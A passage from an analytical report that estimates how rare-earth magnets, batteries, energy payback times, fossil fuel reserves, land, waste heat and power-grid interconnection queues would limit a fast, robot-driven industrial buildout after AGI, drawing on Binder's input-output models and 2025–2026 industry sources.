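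An economy short of magnets could therefore save them for robots and use ordinary motors elsewhere. Wind turbines with gearboxes can use as little as a tenth of the rare earths in those without, according to the manufacturer Vestas. Japan redesigned many products after its 2010 rare-earth dispute with China, and it still uses nearly 30% less rare earths than it did then. Stronger magnets without rare earths may also become available. Niron Magnetics is building a factory in Minnesota to make magnets from iron nitride, which could in theory be nearly as strong as neodymium magnets but may lose strength when hot.

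### China's export controls

China's recent export controls began in 2023 with gallium and germanium, which are used in chips, power electronics and fibre optics. FP Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Critical Minerals Crunch* (2025) reports that China produces 98% of primary gallium and 60% of refined germanium, and that the controls raised gallium prices outside China by 50% to 100%. Van de Graaf's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) reports that China added tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum to the controls, starting in late 2024.

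The price gap has since widened. According to the IEA's July 2026 outlook, gallium costs about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. Companies recover gallium as a by-product of making aluminium. An economy that doubled its aluminium output could recover twice as much gallium, but only if its refineries had the equipment to extract it.

In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply for two months. Car makers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to find magnets, and some slowed or stopped production. China later granted licences and exports recovered, but the IEA's July outlook still put European prices for dysprosium and terbium at about five times the Chinese level.

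In October 2025, China announced much wider export controls. They added five more rare earths, including holmium, which magnet makers had started using in place of the metals restricted in April. They also covered refining equipment, battery materials and goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or technology. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, although the whole rare-earth market is worth only about $6.4 billion. The estimate is close to a worst case because it includes the full price of every car, phone or aircraft that contains an affected magnet and assumes that China grants no licences.

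After a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, China suspended the October rules for a year in November 2025. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause, but only until 10 January 2027, while trade talks continue (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The April licensing requirements never lapsed (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026), so the metals that matter most for motors that run hot still need export licences.

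In June 2026 China also imposed export controls on ten American firms, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to replace Chinese rare-earth supply. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes the controls as largely symbolic for magnet exports but predicts that they will raise the costs of American rare-earth projects and delay them.

### Why the first years would be hardest

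Magnets would hardly slow a buildout that was already well under way. The IEA puts the capital cost of rare-earth projects at about $100,000 per tonne of yearly output for mining and $200,000 for refining. Enough mining and refining capacity to supply 100 million humanoids a year would cost roughly $57 billion, and magnet factories might add another 50%. The total is about 0.25% of the $34 trillion of US buildings and equipment in Binder's model. Even if all of this capital sat idle for its first five years, the effect on growth would be small.

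Even with $57 billion to spend, a country with AGI but no refineries would have to wait for machines that few firms make, get them working and test the output before it had magnets. Until then it would depend on imports, and its supplier would have the strongest reason to cut them off when the robots began to look like a military threat. China already has the licensing system it would need to block these exports.

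Binder's transition model has 20 million robots after about four years. With 3 kg of magnets in each, they would need 60,000 tonnes, or about three and a half years of production outside China. Some magnet factories outside China also rely on Chinese metal. Robot makers could outbid other buyers, because an extra $100 for magnets adds little to the price of a $30,000 robot, but paying more would not help if no magnets were for sale.

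A stockpile would help a great deal. China exported 57,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025, enough for 14 to 28 million humanoid robots. The IEA estimates that a year's worth of all other countries' rare-earth imports from China, including magnets, metals and oxides, would cost a little over $2.5 billion. A government that expected AGI could buy that stockpile in advance for less than the price of one large chip factory.

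Old electronics are another source. The IEA estimates that discarded devices contain about 50,000 tonnes of rare earths. If most of that is in magnets, it could supply around 50 million humanoids. Recyclers leave nearly all of it because removing tiny magnets from thousands of different gadgets costs more than the metal is worth. Cheap robots would be good at this work, but the first few thousand would be more useful elsewhere, and someone would still need to build the recycling plants.

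A prepared country could probably get through the first years with stockpiles, scrap and heavier motors where weight does not matter. Without preparation, it might lose two or three years of robot production while it waited for equipment.

### Batteries

World battery output is already large compared with what robots would need. Denain and Rivière estimate it at about 2 billion kWh of cells a year. If each humanoid carries 2 kWh, 10 million of them would use 1% of a year's output and 100 million would use 10%. With three packs per robot, so that two can charge while the robot works, 100 million robots would use 30%.

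These figures also cast doubt on the claim, repeated by Todd, that batteries for a billion robots would take ten times the world's lithium production. At 2 kWh each, a billion robots would use about one year's output of cells. For the claim to hold, each robot would need closer to 20 kWh. Electric trucks and diggers carry batteries much larger than 20 kWh, and grid storage would need far more cells than the robots.

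Battery materials have the same weakness as magnets, because processing is concentrated in China. Charles Pitts, in the mining publication Skillings, puts China's share of refining capacity for lithium, cobalt and rare earths at 60–90%, with rare earths at the top of the range. The IEA finds that planned production capacity for cathodes, which hold most of a cell's costly metal, equals only about a third of planned lithium mining outside the dominant supplier.

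Lithium could be in short supply in the early years. Producers either evaporate salty water in large ponds, which can take more than a year, or roast hard rock and treat it with sulphuric acid. Lithium prices more than doubled between January 2025 and April 2026, after low prices led companies to cut investment by about 40%. The IEA expects supply to fall short of demand through 2035 even without a robot buildout. Sulphuric acid can also run short. When fighting in the Middle East cut sulphur supplies in 2026, China restricted its exports of the acid, which became the largest cost at some mineral refineries.

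Cobalt is easier to avoid. Its price rose by about 130% after the Democratic Republic of Congo limited cobalt exports, but cells with iron-phosphate cathodes contain neither cobalt nor nickel. At typical energy densities, 2 kWh of these cells weighs about 12 kg instead of 8, but a robot can carry the extra 4 kg, and a battery in a building doesn't need to be light. The main obstacles to making these cells outside China are again equipment, know-how and patents.

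Graphite is harder to replace, since nearly all lithium cells use it for the other electrode. China's suspended October 2025 rules cover graphite for batteries, and the IEA estimates that a complete halt to trade would put over $300 billion of production a year at risk. Factories can make graphite from petroleum coke, but this takes very hot furnaces and a lot of electricity. Sodium cells need no lithium, and they also avoid graphite, usually by using a different form of carbon. They store less energy per kilogram than the best lithium cells, so they would suit power storage and slow vehicles better than agile robots.

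The battery industry has also grown quickly. Sales of electric cars rose from 300,000 in 2014 to over 17 million in 2024, doubling about every 20 months, and cell factories kept up. That is a little slower than the 14-month doubling in Binder's main estimate, but human managers achieved it with ordinary workers and customers who had to be persuaded to buy.

Most of that growth happened in China, where suppliers and experienced engineers were nearby. Northvolt, a Swedish company, made its first cell at the end of 2021 and went bankrupt in early 2025 with output still far below its plans. It had buildings, orders and billions of dollars, but could not get its production line to make enough good cells. An AI that had learned from many other factories might solve such problems in weeks if it could get the data, most of which Chinese cell makers hold.

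## Energy supply, land and heat

Battery plants, smelters, magnet furnaces and the factories that make solar panels and turbines all use a lot of energy, so an economy has to use energy to expand its energy supply. A panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day has an energy payback time of ten days.

### Why payback time caps growth

Suppose an economy puts all its electricity into building panels with a payback time of T years. In a year, each panel produces enough energy to make 1/T new ones, so the growth rate g can be no higher than

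g = 1/T

and the doubling time can be no shorter than 0.69 × T. Using some of the electricity for anything else makes growth slower. Other industries can outgrow the energy supply only while they keep finding ways to use less energy per machine, so a cap on energy soon becomes a cap on everything.

Every industry has a payback time of this kind for its own inputs, since steel mills contain steel and machine tools are used to make machine tools. Binder has calculated these times from the US input-output tables, including what each industry's suppliers use. He assumes emergency utilisation and leaves out equipment that exists only for human workers. The energy industries are the slowest, at about 40 days for oil and gas extraction and 30 for electric power, compared with 18 for steel and 10 for computing.

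If the economy replaced fuels with electricity from present-day solar farms, the payback time of electric power would rise to almost 1.6 years. That alone would cap growth at 0.64 a year. The whole economy would grow at 0.48 a year, rather than the 1.15 possible with today's fuels, so it would double in about 17 months instead of seven.

Solar power is slower to expand than gas because it needs nearly all of its energy input before it starts generating. A gas power station takes little energy to build, and its fuel already contains energy and only has to be pumped out of the ground. Making a solar panel requires melting silicon, glass and aluminium, and the panel then returns energy over decades. In an economy that doubles every year or so, most of that energy comes too late to help.

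### How far oil, gas and coal would go

Fossil fuels would allow faster growth for as long as they lasted. Oil, unlike copper, has mostly been burned, so Binder first estimates how much fuel went into building today's machines and buildings. About a quarter of world output goes into investment, and the industries that make capital goods use 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the average. He concludes that about a third of all the oil extracted so far went into today's capital stock. The table gives his figures from *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

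| Fuel | Extracted so far | Recoverable amount left | Spent on today's capital stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (billion barrels) | 1,572 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Natural gas (trillion cubic metres) | 150 | 790 | 38 |
| Coal (billion tonnes) | 400 | over 9,600 | 130 |

Building a second capital stock would take another 500 billion barrels of oil. Transport, heating and chemicals would bring the total used during the buildout to 700 to 1,000 billion. At that rate, the remaining oil would run out when the economy was 2.5 to 3 times its present size, or after about one and a half doublings. The later barrels would also cost more, since onshore Middle Eastern oil breaks even at $27 a barrel, American shale at $55 and Arctic oil at $90. A robot economy might stretch the oil somewhat further, because it could use electric trucks and build fewer houses and family cars.

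Gas would last longer, because people have used only 16% of it. Binder expects shortages to begin when the economy is eight to ten times its present size, or after about three doublings. Coal would not run out at any plausible size of the economy, but miners would have to dig deeper, which takes more labor. In the United States, a worker at a surface mine in Wyoming's Powder River Basin produces 12 times as much coal an hour as one underground in Appalachia.

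The climate sets an earlier limit. By standard emission factors, burning as much fuel again as the last column of the table shows would release nearly 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Climate scientists expect about 0.45 °C of warming per trillion tonnes, so building a second capital stock this way would warm the planet by about a quarter of a degree. A government that feared falling behind a rival might well accept that. But the world now emits about 38 billion tonnes a year, and an economy ten times as large that burned fuel in the same way would emit 380 billion, enough to add a degree of warming every six years.

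Fossil fuels could therefore power the first doubling or two, and an economy that kept growing would need to replace them soon afterwards.

### Growth without fossil fuels

Binder rebuilds the energy industry in his input-output model to see what replacing fossil fuels would cost. He removes all fossil fuel use and supplies one unit of electricity for every three units of fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. Total electricity demand rises by 42%. Each column of the table gives the yearly growth rate for a grid with a single power source, using a US government laboratory's estimated or projected costs for three different years. The growth rates assume emergency utilisation and include robot and computing costs, but not construction lags.

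| Year of costs | Nuclear | Wind | Solar without storage | Solar with four-hour batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2030 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 2035 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

With fossil fuels at today's costs, the rate is 0.79. It falls to 0.58 if oil and gas take five times as much equipment to extract, which is still higher than the rate with nuclear power or with solar and batteries.

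These figures make Binder's main estimate look optimistic. He estimates a growth rate of 0.59 a year, which means doubling every 1.2 years. To account for energy becoming harder to produce, he doubles the equipment needed for mining and fuel extraction, but this lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.70 before construction lags. For a grid that could run without fossil fuels, his rates before lags are 0.45 with solar and batteries and 0.50 with nuclear. If lags slowed these economies in the same proportion, they would double in about 1.6 to 1.8 years. The 1.2-year figure therefore fits an economy that still burns fuel, or one with better solar technology than the model includes.

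Even the electrified rates may be somewhat too high. One unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel in a truck, but a cement kiln needs about the same heat from either source, and a fast-growing economy makes a lot of cement and steel. The calculation also assumes that plants hardly stop, but four hours of storage can't keep a factory running all night. Some plants could run mainly in daylight, but they would lose much of the gain from longer hours.

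Binder's later calculation gives a growth rate of 0.48 on present-day solar, lower than the 0.61 in the table, although it assumes a leaner economy. The two calculations price solar power differently, and the gap between their results gives some idea of the uncertainty.

### Turbines, reactors and solar farms in 2026

A buildout that began with gas would face a queue for turbines. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, says yearly demand for gas-fired capacity has passed 100 gigawatts (GW), up from an average of 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic. The wait for a new turbine has grown from two years just after the pandemic to five or more, and Mitsubishi is now signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034. Cavada blames limited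 capacity across the supply chain rather than a lack of money.

The American manufacturer GE Vernova (2026) reported orders and reservations for 116 GW of gas equipment in July, up from 100 GW three months earlier. It planned to raise output to 20 GW a year in the third quarter, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. At that pace, existing orders would fill its factories until about the end of 2030. This fits with *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), which reported that the company was taking reservations for 2031. By November, the company expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, at prices per kilowatt nearly 50% above those of 2025, according to *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026).

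Reports differ on how long buyers must wait for a Siemens Energy gas turbine. Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026) quotes a sales executive who said in April that production was sold out and that the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031. The industry training company EUCI reports a wait of about three years, and S&P Global reports that the company has no free capacity until its 2028 financial year and that places for 2029 and 2030 are filling quickly. The shorter wait may apply to smaller turbines or to firm orders without reservations. Siemens Energy had firm orders for about 60 GW and expected to deliver 15 to 16 GW this year. At that rate, the firm orders alone would take nearly four years to fill.

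A government could move robot factories to the front of the queue, but the supply of gas turbines would still be small. Manufacturers worldwide can make only 60 to 70 GW of turbines a year, according to Wood Mackenzie research summarised in Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. The world uses electricity at an average rate of about 3,500 GW, so doubling the supply with gas turbines would take more than 50 years at that output. GE Vernova's plans would double its own production in about seven years. An economy full of robots could expand faster, because GE Vernova has to train skilled workers and serves human customers who might cancel, but the extra turbine factories would still have to be built first.

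Nuclear reactors take longer to build than solar farms. The two newest at the Vogtle plant in Georgia each took more than ten years from the start of construction to commercial operation. Chinese builders usually need five to seven years, and in the 1990s a Japanese consortium built one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in about four. Binder's growth rate of 0.50 for nuclear power doesn't include construction time. If a reactor takes five years to build, the average part sits idle for two and a half years. In an economy growing at 0.4 a year, that has the same effect as needing 2.7 times as much equipment with no delay. For a solar farm that takes a year to build, the multiple is 1.2. Including construction time would therefore eliminate nuclear power's small lead over solar with batteries.

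Solar is the easiest of the three to expand quickly. A crew can build a large solar farm in about a year, and much of the work is a simple, repeated task that robots could do in parallel. The world's panel factories can already make more than 1,000 GW of panels a year, well above what buyers install. That figure is the panels' output in full sun. Nights and clouds reduce the average to about a sixth, or 170 GW, which is still over twice what all the turbine makers can supply.

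If panel production started at that level and doubled every year, new panels would match the world's present electricity supply after about four years. If production doubled every two years, as it has when demand was strong, this would take about six years. The faster case agrees well with Binder's transition model, in which electricity and other utilities take about four years to double. Storage and grid connections would have to keep up.

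### A solar panel built to last a year

Later doublings could be much faster with a different kind of solar power. Conventional panels last about 25 years, and most of their weight protects them from the weather. If the power supply doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build its replacements. Binder has used this idea to design a system that minimizes embodied energy, the energy used to make the system and its materials.

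Making the materials more efficiently would save little energy, because chemistry sets a minimum energy for turning iron ore into iron or bauxite into aluminium, and the best plants already use only about twice that minimum. Binder therefore saves energy mainly by using less material.

His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, like the sheeting farmers spread over crops. Robots would unroll it on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. The film has two layers of perovskite in the middle, forming what is called a tandem cell. Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that half a micrometre of each layer is enough. The upper layer absorbs visible light, and the lower one absorbs the infrared light that passes through. Thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep out water, and a hard layer of silica protects against scratches.

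Each square metre of panel weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 MJ to make. Nearly half of that energy goes into the plastic and most of the rest into the moisture barriers. In a sunny place, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Binder assumes that the panel converts 25% of it and then loses a fifth to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. The panel therefore generates the energy used to make it in 1.2 days. This rises to 1.7 days after including the energy used to make the cables that collect the current and the converter that raises its voltage.

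Binder chooses iron-air batteries to store energy for the night. Charging turns iron oxide into metallic iron, and letting the iron rust again releases electricity. The chemical bonds that limit how much energy a kilogram of any material can store also determine how much energy it takes to make that material. A battery can avoid this constraint only if its active ingredient takes almost no energy to obtain, as is the case with iron ore. Turning the original ore into metal takes three electrons per iron atom, but each discharge releases only two, so the first charge uses extra energy that the battery never returns. This extra energy is the largest part of the energy needed to make the battery.

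Binder's design has enough battery storage for about twelve hours. Making the battery takes 3.8 MJ for every MJ it can deliver, and it returns only 55% of the electricity put into it, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries. But Binder estimates that lithium-ion batteries take about ten times as much material for the same storage.

The table adds up the energy needed to build a complete system that sends its power 1,000 km. The lines and converters take more energy to build than the panels and batteries combined.

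| Part of the system | Energy to build it (MJ per watt delivered) | Payback time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Whole system | 0.90 | 10.4 |

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a doubling every week only if factories took no energy to build. They do take energy, and a fast-growing economy has little time to recover it. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 million MJ to build and makes aluminium containing 62 million MJ of embodied energy a year, so it has to run for about 16 days before its aluminium embodies as much energy as was used to build the cell.

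At a growth rate of g per day, the average machine has been running for only 1/g days. If a production step adds t days to the payback time and its equipment takes b days to break even, the step really costs t × (1 + g·b). Adding up all 36 steps gives

g × (10.4 + 154·g) = 1

where 154 is the sum of t × b for every step. The solution is g = 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories brings this to 16 days.

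The doubling time does not depend heavily on any one assumption. If materials waited twelve days at every step of the supply chain, it would still be no more than about a month. If factories used as much equipment as today's do, instead of lighter new designs, it would be 32 days. Binder assumes that robots could build most of the factories in two or three weeks, far faster than anything people have done. But if each took six months, like Tesla's plant in Shanghai, the same equation gives a doubling time of about 33 days. The factories would account for more of the cost, but growth would still be much faster than with present-day solar.

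The technology is less certain than the calculations. Nobody has made perovskite tandem cells on a commercial scale. The best laboratory cells convert 28% of sunlight into electricity, but perovskites break down in damp air, and the design needs a thin film to survive a year of rain, hail and wind on open ground. The battery depends on a catalyst of iron, nitrogen and carbon that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. A simpler catalyst would cut the battery's efficiency to about 50%, but that would matter much less than a panel failing after a month. The AI model Claude helped design the system and estimated the size and construction time of its factories, but nobody has tested these estimates by building one.

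These numbers apply only to the energy supply, so they don't mean that the whole economy could double in 16 days. When Binder makes energy free in his input-output model, growth rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months, because machine tools and steel then become the slowest industries to copy. He thinks mining and smelting could also become much faster, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, whose supply chains are long and hard to analyse from basic physics.

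Energy would also limit very small machines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that robots could eventually double in less than a day before they filled the Earth. Algae double in a few hours, but they don't make power lines or store electricity for a factory. Binder argues that even advanced nanotechnology would need weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country. If it used power where and when it was generated, the thickness of the solar panels would be the main limit, and he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

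### Land and scarce elements

The world now uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (TW). Solar panels supplying 40 watts per square metre would have to cover 450,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Sweden, to provide that much. If energy use doubled each time the economy did, the panels would cover most of the Sahara after four doublings. Covering all the world's land would supply about 6,000 TW, 333 times current use, and demand would reach that level after a little over eight doublings.

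In the design with storage and a 1,000 km line, losses in batteries and power lines reduce the electricity delivered per square metre of panel from 40 watts to about 27. Supplying 18 TW would then take 680,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Texas, and covering all land would supply about 4,000 TW. The practical limit is lower, because that land includes Antarctica, forests, cloudy coasts and places where people live and grow food. Covering the sea with floating panels as well would add less than two doublings, since the Earth's entire surface is only 3.4 times its land area.

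Some materials would run short before land did. The table compares Binder's estimates of the materials the solar power system needs with present reserves, assuming that no other industry draws on those reserves.

| Element | Main use in the design | Power supply at which reserves run out (TW) | Doublings from 18 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | Light-absorbing layers | 60 | 1.8 |
| Iodine | Light-absorbing layers | 70 | 1.9 |
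| Tin | Light-absorbing layers and contacts | 480 | 4.7 |
| Nickel | Batteries | 540 | 4.9 |
| Copper | Cables and converters | 1,100 | 5.9 |
| Iron | Batteries and pylons | 3,200 | 7.5 |

Iodine and caesium would run short first, but those shortages are probably the easiest to avoid. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and engineers could probably make perovskite cells without caesium. Copper would be a bigger problem. By Binder's figures, known deposits would run out at 1,700 TW, when panels covered little more than a quarter of the land, although he writes that copper would become a constraint only once they covered most of it. Machines and buildings would also need copper, so the shortage would come even sooner unless aluminium replaced copper.

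The panels' short life also makes recycling essential. A system supplying 18 TW would leave nearly 70 million tonnes of worn-out film and staples a year, including about a million tonnes of lead. If nobody recovered the caesium, caesium reserves would last only about three years even without growth. Once growth slowed, heavier panels that lasted for decades would make more sense.

### Waste heat

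Nearly all the energy people use, currently 18 TW, ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 0.035 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. By that measure, today's waste heat warms the planet by less than 0.03 °C, and waste heat would have to reach about 2,000 TW to cause 3 °C of warming.

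Nuclear power would reach 2,000 TW of heat soonest, because a nuclear power station releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. A world using 18 TW of nuclear electricity would release 54 TW of heat, just over five doublings short of that level. Fusion plants that made electricity from steam would have the same problem.

Solar panels use energy that was already reaching the Earth, but they add heat because they are darker than most of the ground they cover. If desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight and panels reflect 10%, then under 200 watts of sunlight per square metre the panels absorb an extra 50 watts and produce 40 watts of electricity. At that ratio, extra heat would reach 2,000 TW when the panels supplied about 1,600 TW of electricity, after six and a half doublings. Replacing dark forest with panels would add less heat, but felling the forest would release carbon.

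This rough estimate ignores clouds, changes in the wind, and possible remedies such as white surfaces elsewhere or reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Even so, Shulman's allowance of about ten doublings of energy use looks too generous for a planet where people still live. Ten doublings from 18 TW would release about 36 watts of heat per square metre, enough to warm the Earth by around 10 °C before counting further warming from extra water vapour and melted ice. At Binder's main doubling time of 1.2 years, a solar economy would reach the 3 °C level after about eight years of steady growth, roughly two years before its panels covered all the land.

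## Power grids

A power grid uses high-voltage lines to carry electricity over long distances, for example from solar panels in a desert to a distant smelter. For the same power, doubling the voltage halves the current and cuts the heat lost in the wires to a quarter, so transformers raise the voltage at the power station and lower it near the user. Substations house the transformers along with switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that isolate a faulty line.

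A grid operator also has to keep supply and demand equal from second to second. On 22 July 2026, after a routine disturbance, American data centres suddenly moved nearly 3.9 GW of demand to their own generators. *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) calls it the largest such transfer in the history of PJM, which runs the grid in the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. PJM kept the system stable, but such transfers have affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. Because one user can disturb so many others, power plants and large factories need permission to connect, and engineers first study how each would affect the lines around it.

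### Years in the queue

American interconnection queues held 1,919 GW of proposed power plants and storage at the end of June, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). That is well above the roughly 1,320 GW of plants the country had at the end of 2024, but companies will never build most of it. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of a July 2026 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

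Plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years since applying, down from 5.5 years for those that opened in 2025. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) found that the typical wait was 22 months in 2008.

Building a large solar farm takes about a year, roughly a fifth of the 4.8-year wait. For plants of 20 MW or more, the studies that lead to a connection agreement have taken a median of about 30 months. Plants built in 2024 took 35 months to go from agreement to operation, compared with 19 months for those built in 2015. (The 30 and 35 months come from different samples, so they don't add up to the total wait.) In California, solar farms built since 2018 have typically needed more than four years after signing an agreement. Rand and colleagues attribute this mainly to power contracts, permits and unfinished transmission lines.

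Texas connects new power plants faster than other regions because it lets them connect before the surrounding network is upgraded, then orders some of them to cut output when the lines are full. In other regions, a new plant often has to wait for those upgrades. Agreements in Texas have taken an average of 23 months, compared with about three years elsewhere. A robot economy could accept the same tradeoff, since getting less power when the lines are full is much better than waiting another year for any.

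AI should also be able to speed up the studies. When one project withdraws, engineers may have to recalculate the effects of nearby projects, and software could do this immediately. Many grid operators already use automation and AI for this work. Regulators have also tried simpler remedies, such as larger deposits to discourage speculative applications. In November the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees transmission between states, approved faster studies for the Midwestern operator MISO. Without them, about 125 GW of projects would have faced delays, according to *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (Howland, 2026).

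### Transformers and long lines

A plant with permission to connect still needs equipment. *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* (Amoah, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that power infrastructure and electrical equipment will hold back data centres more than chips will. The IEA estimated in early 2025 that buyers waited up to four years for a large transformer and two to three years for cables. Waits for high-voltage circuit breakers have reached two years or more. Binder estimates that a large transformer takes about three months to make, so more than nine-tenths of a four-year wait is due to backlog.

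Robots could help clear this backlog, because workers still wind many large transformer coils by hand. But new transformer factories would also need more of the special steel used in the cores.

New long-distance lines take even longer, and most of that time passes before construction starts. SunZia, an 885 km line from New Mexico to Arizona, can carry 3 GW. Its developers applied to cross federal land in 2008, started building about fifteen years later, in 2023, and planned to open the line in 2026.

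Germany's SuedLink, a 700 km line meant to bring 4 GW of northern wind power to the south, has a similar history. Parliament confirmed the need for it in 2013, then decided in 2015 to put it underground after people objected to pylons. Construction began in 2023, with completion planned for 2028, six years later than first planned. Burying the cables also added physical work, since crews had to dig a trench for most of the route.

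China builds much larger lines in about the same time. Construction of the Changji–Guquan line began in January 2016, and the line entered service in September 2019. It is about 3,300 km long, nearly four times the length of SunZia, and can carry 12 GW, four times as much power. Planning and approval for such lines typically take a year or two, partly because the state plans large desert power projects together with the lines that will serve them.

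Long transmission lines take three to five years to build, so even a government that waived every permit would probably wait years for its first one. Robot crews could shorten construction considerably by working on hundreds of pylons at once, if the parts were available.

As with mines, the wait for a power line matters less once growth is under way, because planners can start the line years before the power plant that will use it. If a finished plant still had to wait a year for its line in an economy growing at 0.6 a year, the delay would slow growth as much as needing 1.8 times as much equipment.

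### What money and urgency can buy

The data-centre boom of 2025 and 2026 is the best available evidence of how far rich buyers in a hurry can bypass the grid. They care much more about getting power soon than about its price, as Casey Handmer, who runs the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, told Patel in the interview *China is killing the US on energy*. Electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of running an AI model, so a company can pay several times the normal price for it.

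Elon Musk's company xAI set the example with Colossus, its data centre in Memphis. It bought an existing building, tapped a nearby gas line and trucked in generators. xAI says it had the first 100,000 AI chips running within 122 days, in the summer of 2024. Its 150 MW grid connection followed in spring 2025, about ten months after the chips started running. By then the company had up to 35 gas turbines on the site, with about 420 MW of capacity, and faced a dispute over air pollution. In July 2025 the county gave it a permit for only 15 of them.

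On-site gas therefore saved xAI most of a year, but it is hard to repeat on a large scale. Handmer told Patel that there were enough rental turbines to do this once, maybe twice. Later buyers have to join the queue for new turbines, which now stretches into the 2030s.

Fuel cells avoid the queue for gas turbines because they make electricity from gas chemically. In July 2025, Bloom Energy promised to supply Oracle with enough fuel cells to power a whole data centre within 90 days. But Bloom planned for a manufacturing capacity of only 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, about 3% of what the turbine makers can supply.

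New data centres could also use spare capacity in the existing grid. Operators size their networks for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a data centre that can switch to batteries in those hours could connect without new lines. Handmer mentions former aluminium smelters, which already have strong grid connections, and old power stations that run at 40–50% of capacity but could run at about 80%. A buildout could use these sites quickly, but he thinks the United States has only a handful, so they would soon be full.

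### New federal rules for large users

Buyers who want a normal connection face rules that are still changing. PJM has no queue for large users and relies on utilities to report the demand they expect, according to *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026). On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting data centres, factories and other large users. It asked for faster studies, clearer rules on who pays for new lines, and new services for users that can reduce their demand.

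The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). They also fell short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). FERC made clear that states keep their authority over where companies may build power plants and what retail customers pay.

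That division of powers has already caused delay. PJM proposed cutting off large users during shortages if they had not brought matching new generation. On 9 October, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

PJM filed a new proposal on 16 November under which it would study power plants and large users together and finish in one year instead of two (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*). Flexible users could get interim service while crews upgrade the network. Other operators' filings that day focused on flexible demand, users that bring their own generation, and making costs clear (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM wants a decision within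 120 days, or by mid-March 2027.

Some large customers oppose the PJM plan. Writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, Miller (2026) predicts in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the plan would slow connections for both power plants and users. Even if it works as PJM hopes, it would save a year of study but would not make transformers arrive sooner.

### Could an automated economy do without a grid?

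A new industrial economy could avoid most of these waits by putting factories next to their power supply. Distance greatly affects the energy payback time of Binder's lightweight solar design, as the table shows.

| Distance from panels to user | Payback with storage (days) | Payback without storage (days) |
|---|---|---|
| On site | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 km | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 500 km | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 km | 10.4 | 12.3 |
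| 3,000 km | 28.4 | 43.1 |

A longer line takes more aluminium and steel. It also loses more power, so the panels and batteries have to be larger to deliver the same amount. Above a length somewhere between 500 and 1,000 km, adding batteries saves energy overall because they let the line carry a steady current day and night. A line without storage needs about 2.5 times as much conductor to handle the midday peak.

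Binder estimates that the energy supply could double in 10 days if the power is used on site, or in 16 days if it is sent 1,000 km. Distance would matter less with today's panels, which take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. The same 1,000 km line would lengthen that time by roughly an eighth, mostly because extra panels would be needed to make up for its losses. For the first generation of solar farms, the years spent waiting for a line are a much bigger problem than the energy used to build it.

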